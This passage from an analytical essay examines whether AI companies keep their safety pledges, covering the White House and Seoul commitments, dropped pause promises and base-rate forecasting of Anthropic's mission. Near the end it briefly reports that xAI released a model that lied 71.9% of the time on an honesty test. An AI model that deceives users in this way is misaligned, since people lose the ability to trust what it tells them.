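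The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that anyone would need to copy a model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The researchers give 22.9% at another point, but only 17% fits the scores they report for individual companies.)

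Companies could reasonably object to some of these marks. With one exception, the commitments did not oblige them to publish what they had done, so a company that scored zero may have acted without reporting it. Describing a security system in detail can also help thieves. Some signatories hardly develop models at all, so a promise to guard model weights barely applies to them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge all three problems but reply that, for each part of the security commitment, at least one company documented what it had done, so others could have said more without much risk.

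The same method also made some scores too high. Fourteen companies received full marks on the four indicators for labelling AI-generated images and sound, worth 13 of the 100 points, in many cases because they made no such products. The researchers also gave credit for any reasonable step, even if the company's other actions undermined it. For example, OpenAI received its point for advancing safety research in the year it dissolved the team it had promised 20% of its computing power.

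The companies' actions followed their interests fairly closely. All 16 described what their models can do, which also helps advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government, and only Anthropic reported a programme to detect insider threats.

Wang and colleagues had no scores from before July 2023, so their results don't show that the commitments changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined in September. The researchers suspect that the early group's practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect. They recommend that companies report what they did differently because of a pledge.

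### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework would define which risks were intolerable and what the company would do if a model came close to them. Twenty companies eventually signed. Eight had not published a framework by late 2025, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The other 12 kept the easiest part of the promise by publishing one, though some were late. xAI published a draft on time but missed its own deadline for the final version, which it published in August 2025.

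Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was about 18%, a third of the 54% a company would earn by copying the best practice of each of its peers. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, and the signatories never promised to manage risk as those industries do. The more serious finding is that the frameworks are often too vague to show whether a company has kept its commitments.

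*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for hiring outside reviewers and names Anthropic and G42, an Abu Dhabi company, as the two that had promised to do so. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic will commission a review about once a year, but the review will cover only whether the company followed its procedures. The chemical industry's auditors also checked procedures, and pollution did not measurably fall.

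In a stronger promise, the Seoul text says signatories would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Anthropic signed this promise, which makes no exception for what competitors do. That is hard to reconcile with its statement that it cannot commit to such limits unilaterally. Anthropic could reply that each company sets its own thresholds and may define them by comparison with rivals. OpenAI had already reserved that freedom in April 2025, when it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But a limit that loosens whenever a competitor behaves badly offers little protection when people would most want it.

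The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, publishes a recurring AI Safety Index, most recently in summer 2026. The index grades safety practices in general, including many that companies never promised, so it does not measure whether they kept their pledges. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the best overall grade, a C+. Eleven months later, the institute attacked Anthropic in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). A company can be more careful than its rivals and still not be careful enough, so the two verdicts are compatible.

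### Revising a pledge and breaking it

| Pledge | Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2015: research free of the need for profit | Dropped | For-profit arm in 2019, PBC in 2025 |
| OpenAI, 2018: help a safety-conscious rival that is close to success | Untested | OpenAI decides when it applies |
| OpenAI, 2019: cap on investors' returns | Dropped | Ended in the 2025 conversion |
| OpenAI, 2023: 20% of computing power for one safety problem | Dropped | Reportedly never delivered, later reworded |
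| OpenAI, 2025: conditions agreed with attorneys general | Untested | No public dispute |
| xAI, 2023: benefit corporation status | Dropped | Ended by May 2024 without an announcement |
| Anthropic, 2023: stricter safeguards at the first threshold | Kept | Activated in May 2025 |
| Anthropic, 2023: pause if safeguards are not ready | Dropped | Withdrawn in February 2026, before it applied |
| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust as a check on the board | Untested | No known conflict with management |
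| Anthropic: no mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons | Kept | Refused the Pentagon and lost business |
| White House, 2023: eight commitments | Partly kept | Companies documented 53% on average |
| Seoul, 2024: publish a safety framework | Kept by 12, missed by 8 | Some of the 12 were late |
| Seoul, 2024: no model above the risk thresholds | Untested | Companies set and interpret the thresholds |

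A company can drop a pledge by breaking it or by openly revising it. Breaking a pledge means acting against it while letting people believe it still holds. If the reports are right, OpenAI did this with its computing promise. A company revises a pledge openly when it publishes the new wording and its reasons before doing anything the old wording forbade. Anthropic did this with its pause pledge, and wrote that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while less careful rivals continued.

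When a company openly revises a pledge, employees who joined because of the old promise can object or leave, and customers can compare the texts. After a silent change, like xAI's, employees and customers go on relying on a promise that no longer exists. But an open revision can still be a bad one, and it removes the same protection as a silent one.

The companies' best argument for revising a pledge is that keeping an outdated promise can defeat its purpose. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anthropic's own models raise the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and that its influence on other developers lowers it by 3. If Anthropic paused alone and lost that influence, the risk would rise by 1 point. If its influence lowers the risk by only half a point, the same pause would reduce the risk by 1.5 points. Nobody has measured either effect, and Anthropic has a strong commercial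 interest in believing that its influence is large.

Williams and Freund also argue that keeping the promise on paper would have given Anthropic a reason to deny that its models had reached a dangerous level, or to use the escape clause and play down the extra risk. They prefer a company that admits it will not pause. OpenAI could make a similar case about its founding aim, since its founders hoped to fund leading research with donations and then found that computing would cost billions.

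The weak point in Anthropic's case is that competition was not new. The escape clause shows that the company had considered less careful rivals from the start, and a promise to pause is only useful when others are moving ahead. Its forecasts of government action and of how clearly tests would show danger did change, but those changes are better reasons for revising the thresholds than for giving up the pause. Williams and Freund think that if regulation is the only real solution, as Anthropic argues, the company should be campaigning harder for it than it has.

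When a company makes a promise, it could reduce this problem by writing down which assumptions the promise depends on and who will decide whether they have failed. Anthropic's board made that decision for the pause, and xAI needed no outsider's agreement to change its legal status. But two state officials could object to OpenAI's plan to free itself from its non-profit, and OpenAI changed the plan.

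## What base rate to apply to an AI company's mission

An engineer with a job offer from Anthropic, or a state official deciding how closely to watch OpenAI, has to judge the company's mission before most of the situations that would test it have arisen. They can start with the base rate, which is how often similar companies have stuck to their missions. That rate depends heavily on which companies count as similar.

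### Choosing a reference class

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman explained the method with a story that *Reference class forecasting* (2023) reprints from an interview. About 50 years earlier, he and some colleagues were writing a school textbook, and he asked each of them to write down how long it would take to hand the finished book to the education ministry. Every answer was between one and a half and two and a half years. He then asked a colleague who was an expert on curricula how other groups had done from that stage. The expert said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had taken less than seven or eight years. He had known this when he wrote down his own optimistic answer, but he had been thinking only about their own book.

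Founders who promise to put humanity first may be judging their own prospects without considering how similar cases turned out. Jason Collins explains in *The outside view* that Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo recommended finding a class of past cases, seeing how their outcomes were distributed, and deciding where the present case belongs among them.

The first step, choosing a reference class, is already difficult for Anthropic because it is a public benefit corporation, a listed technology company and a firm whose trustees can choose directors. Hájek points out in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the probability of an event can change with how it is classified. *Multitudinous outside views* observes that the choice of class depends on a prior idea of what makes two cases similar, so no neutral rule can pick the right one. Kahneman advised trying several classes and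 thinking harder if they disagree.

Almost no cases remain if the class is limited to companies that closely resemble Anthropic. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) consider only companies where self-appointed guardians of a mission can override investors. They found three: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2021 the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because they thought the licensee's sales conflicted with the company's mission. In 2022 its owner, Unilever, gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling there permanently. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, then took him back after 700 of 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft.

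Fried and Reiter conclude that such guardians can be "worse than useless". But Anthropic's trustees have had no comparable conflict, so the conclusion relies on two cases. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, would call this an analogy, because a proper reference class needs a larger sample and a closer resemblance. The class of foundation-owned companies, which are more common in Europe, looks more encouraging. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, cites research on these companies. They tend to be fairly profitable, and some scholars think they preserve a mission better, though others doubt that this lasts.

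### What the candidate classes measured

Larger classes have better data, but researchers counted different things in each.

| Reference class | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose statements | Change in the share of Roundtable signatories with a violation, relative to similar firms | −3.4 points, not statistically significant |
| Dated or monitored pledges | Share of pledges kept | About 60% of emissions targets due in 2020; 92% of cage-free egg pledges due by 2024 |
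| Benefit corporations | Share that published a report the law required | 8 of 100 |
| AI companies, shared commitments | Share of White House indicators with public evidence of compliance | 53% on average |
| AI companies, individual pledges | Share kept, among well-known pledges by OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic that have an outcome | 2 of 7 |

Averaging these numbers would be meaningless, because a pledge effect and a share of promises kept are different quantities. Suppose 100 companies pledge to cut their emissions and 90 do, but the same 90 would have done so anyway. The companies kept 90% of their pledges, though the pledge effect is zero. Now suppose another 100 companies pledge to raise wages. Without the pledge none would have done so, and with it 15 do. They kept only 15% of their pledges, but the pledge effect is 15 percentage points.

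The 53% that Wang and colleagues calculated only shows how much companies documented, and the benefit corporations' missing reports only show weak enforcement.

The engineer's question is about promises that have become expensive, and even the overall share of pledges kept can't answer it. Suppose 70 of 100 pledges are cheap to keep and 30 are expensive. If companies keep 57 of the cheap ones and 3 of the expensive ones, they keep 60% overall but only 10% of the expensive ones. If they keep 48 and 12, the overall rate is still 60%, but they keep 40% of the expensive ones. Published totals rarely separate the two groups. As long as companies keep cheap pledges more often than expensive ones, the overall rate overestimates how likely a company is to keep its mission under pressure.

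### Updating on what a company does

Kahneman asked his colleagues about a definite event, the delivery of a finished book. The claim that "the mission will hold when it is costly" needs to be made just as definite. It could mean, for example, that a company will delay its main model by six months if its own tests find a serious danger, even while a rival launches.

Suppose a reader gives this a 20% chance. The figure is illustrative, like all the others in this calculation, but it is a reasonable one given how seldom the AI companies' own pledges have lasted. To update it, the reader first converts it to odds, the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

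0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25

The company then turns down a large contract because of its principles. The reader thinks that 60% of companies that would delay their model would also refuse such a contract, compared with 20% of companies that would not delay. The refusal is therefore three times likelier if the claim is true, so the reader multiplies the odds by three and converts the result back to a probability:

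0.25 × 3 = 0.75

0.75 / (1 + 0.75) = 43%

A dropped pledge is evidence in the other direction, and the calculation is the same. If 40% of companies that would delay their model would still withdraw a formal promise to pause, and 80% of companies that wouldn't delay would withdraw one, then a withdrawal halves the odds that the company would delay.

| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | New odds | Probability |
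|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| Refuses an expensive contract | 3 | 0.75 | 43% |
| Drops a promise to pause | 1/2 | 0.125 | 11% |
| Does both | 3/2 | 0.375 | 27% |

Anthropic did both in the same week of February 2026. A reader who accepts these multipliers should have become slightly more confident in its mission. But someone who thinks the refusal also helped Anthropic keep its staff might expect 40% of less committed companies to refuse too. The refusal then multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the week's events together lower that reader's confidence from 20% to 16%. People who agree on all the facts may therefore disagree about Anthropic because they have different views of what a less principled company would have done.

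How a company drops a pledge also matters. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing in advance that it would not keep its promise, but still thinks it broke promises people had relied on and made future trust harder. A reader might halve the odds for an open withdrawal and divide them by five for a silent one like xAI's. Dividing by five would reduce a 20% probability to about 5%.

A reader can easily count evidence twice in such a calculation. Anthropic's refusal and its later lawsuit follow from one decision, so the reader should not multiply by three for each. The base rate can also already include the evidence. The two kept pledges in the AI companies' record are both Anthropic's, so anyone judging Anthropic should leave its pledges out of the base rate. Replacing them with Google's 2018 exclusions and its 2014 agreement about DeepMind's technology leaves six pledges with an outcome,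 none of them kept.

Zero successes in six cases still leaves some chance of success. A common correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 1 in 8, or 12.5%. Applying the multipliers of 3 and 0.5 to the odds then gives 18%, compared with 27% from the original starting point.

### Reasons to think AI companies are different

Few of the companies in the larger classes had anyone with the power to put a mission ahead of investors. OpenAI's Foundation has that power on questions of safety. The failures at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI are also partial evidence for such structures, because in both cases guardians acted on their mission at investors' expense, although they then lost.

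Anthropic's trustees are weaker than OpenAI's Foundation. Fried and Reiter describe a "kill switch" that lets a supermajority of stockholders end the Trust and remove the directors it appointed. They like it because it should discourage the trustees from doing too much, but it also makes the trustees less likely to insist on an unpopular delay. *Amoral Drift* points out another weakness. Anthropic's lawyers say the company and large enough groups of its stockholders can sue the trustees, but neither is likely to sue them for allowing an unsafe strategy that makes money.

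For now, Anthropic's founders matter more than its trustees. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's prospectus that the founders will largely run the company through a special share, and that they and the employees can together overrule the Trust. If the founders believe what they say about the danger of AI, their control might protect the mission better than a board elected by investors. At the stock exchange in November, Dario Amodei spoke of "an obsession with safety and public benefit", according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The founders have also promised to give away 80% of their wealth, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). If they do, they will keep only 20 cents of each extra dollar they gain by neglecting the mission.

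But sincere founders are not always cautious. A founder who thinks AI is dangerous and rivals are careless can conclude that the mission requires staying ahead of them. This is roughly why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. A founder who plans to give money away may also see higher profits as a way to do more good.

AI companies depend on researchers who are hard to replace, which gives their staff unusual power. OpenAI's employees used it to reverse the board's dismissal of the chief executive within days, opposing directors who believed they were defending the mission. *Amoral Drift* calls such employees "superstakeholders" because they own shares and provide skills the company cannot do without. A sale of employees' shares in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. The chapter's account of employees' motives is admittedly speculative, and some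 may simply have thought the dismissal was unfair. Still, staff who own valuable shares lose money when a company delays a model, so their leverage protects the mission only if they care more about it than about that loss.

### Reasons to expect the usual result

Google also had founders with most of the votes and engineers who could force managers to abandon projects, yet it deleted its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

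Competition also puts more pressure on AI companies than on most Roundtable signatories. A supermarket that raises wages loses some profit, but an AI company that pauses for six months could lose its place among the leaders. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard their safety policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate the cost. Nineteen months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, as Gallagher notes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), outside reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned commitments to pause. Several of the reviewers have long worried about advanced AI, which may make them harsh judges.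 The four cases also share a cause, the race between these companies, so they are not independent evidence.

The need for capital makes a pause still more expensive. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If it had to pay that evenly over ten years (an invented schedule), it would owe $80 billion a year whether or not it had a new model to sell. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to a filing that Lévesque (2026) cites in *Public Good or Private Gain?*

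The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called the tendency of listed companies to shed social commitments "amoral drift". In their account, boards fear that a bidder who promises higher profits will take over the company, and believe that they owe shareholders the highest possible value. Anthropic's founders are fairly safe from a takeover, and its legal form relaxes the duty to shareholders, so their theory fits it poorly. *Amoral Drift* argues that staff and suppliers can set off the same drift. Altman once said that OpenAI's work would effectively stop if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

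Governments can push in the same direction, as the Pentagon did when it punished Anthropic for refusing its terms. Few of the companies in the larger reference classes faced a customer with that much power.

Lévesque compared Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have three different legal structures, and concluded that all of them resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest". Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is a clear exception, unless it expected to profit from refusing. But the comparison still weakens the case that unusual ownership is a reason to disregard the record of ordinary companies.

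The broad wording of these missions also makes them hard to test. In its 2021 charter, Anthropic promised to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit (Willison, 2026). Either version could justify releasing a powerful model or holding it back. If nobody can show that a company broke its mission, the company will always appear to have kept it, and a high success rate would mean nothing. A forecast therefore has to be about specific conduct, such as the six-month delay.

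These arguments justify keeping AI companies in the same reference class as other companies that made pledges, but with wider uncertainty. An unusual trust or a sincere founder is better treated as evidence for adjusting the base rate, by a multiplier the reader has to defend, than as a reason to ignore what happened at the other companies.

### Missing data

Seven AI pledges with a known outcome are far too few for a precise base rate. Two of the seven were kept, and even if they were a random sample, the true share of pledges kept could be anywhere between about 4% and 71%. The sample is also not random, because people remember pledges that caused a dispute.

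Uneven reporting can badly distort the count. Suppose journalists report 90% of dropped pledges but only 30% of kept ones. Two reported successes would then represent about 6.7 real ones, and five reported failures about 5.6, so companies would have kept 55% of their pledges, not the 29% that the reported cases suggest. Some successes probably do go unreported. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that several AI laboratories have delayed or restricted releases after their own evaluations. But companies also drop pledges quietly, so the correction could go the other way.

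Vivid cases also influence people more than they should. In an experiment that Collins describes, 90% of participants chose a treatment with a 90% success rate when they also read a story about a patient it had helped, but only 39% chose it when the story was about a patient it had failed. Google's deleted exclusions and Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon could have a similar effect on anyone judging the next AI company.

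Costly tests of a pledge are rarer still. Some pledges failed when keeping them would probably have cost a modest amount. Gallagher reports that xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a standard honesty test, then a week later released one that lied 71.9% of the time. The company said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Delaying a leading model by six months would be a much harder test. Anthropic made a similar delay when it had a first version of Claude ready by mid-2022 but held it back until March 2023, to do safety research and avoid speeding up a race. The same delay would cost Anthropic far more today because it had no established business to protect then.

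A pledge counted as kept can also be broken later. In 2019, a count would have included Google's exclusions as kept at considerable expense, but Google later dropped them. Anthropic has kept its exclusions for the nine months since it refused the Pentagon, but it may still drop them.

Better records would help more than a more sophisticated calculation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that outside checks on whether companies follow their safety frameworks remain limited, partly because there are no standard audits. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI weakened its commitment to outside testing between two versions of its framework, and suggest companies publish a log explaining each change. A public register could go further by recording every pledge on the day a company makes it, along with what would count as breaking it. Researchers could then count the pledges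 companies kept without anyone noticing, as well as those they dropped.
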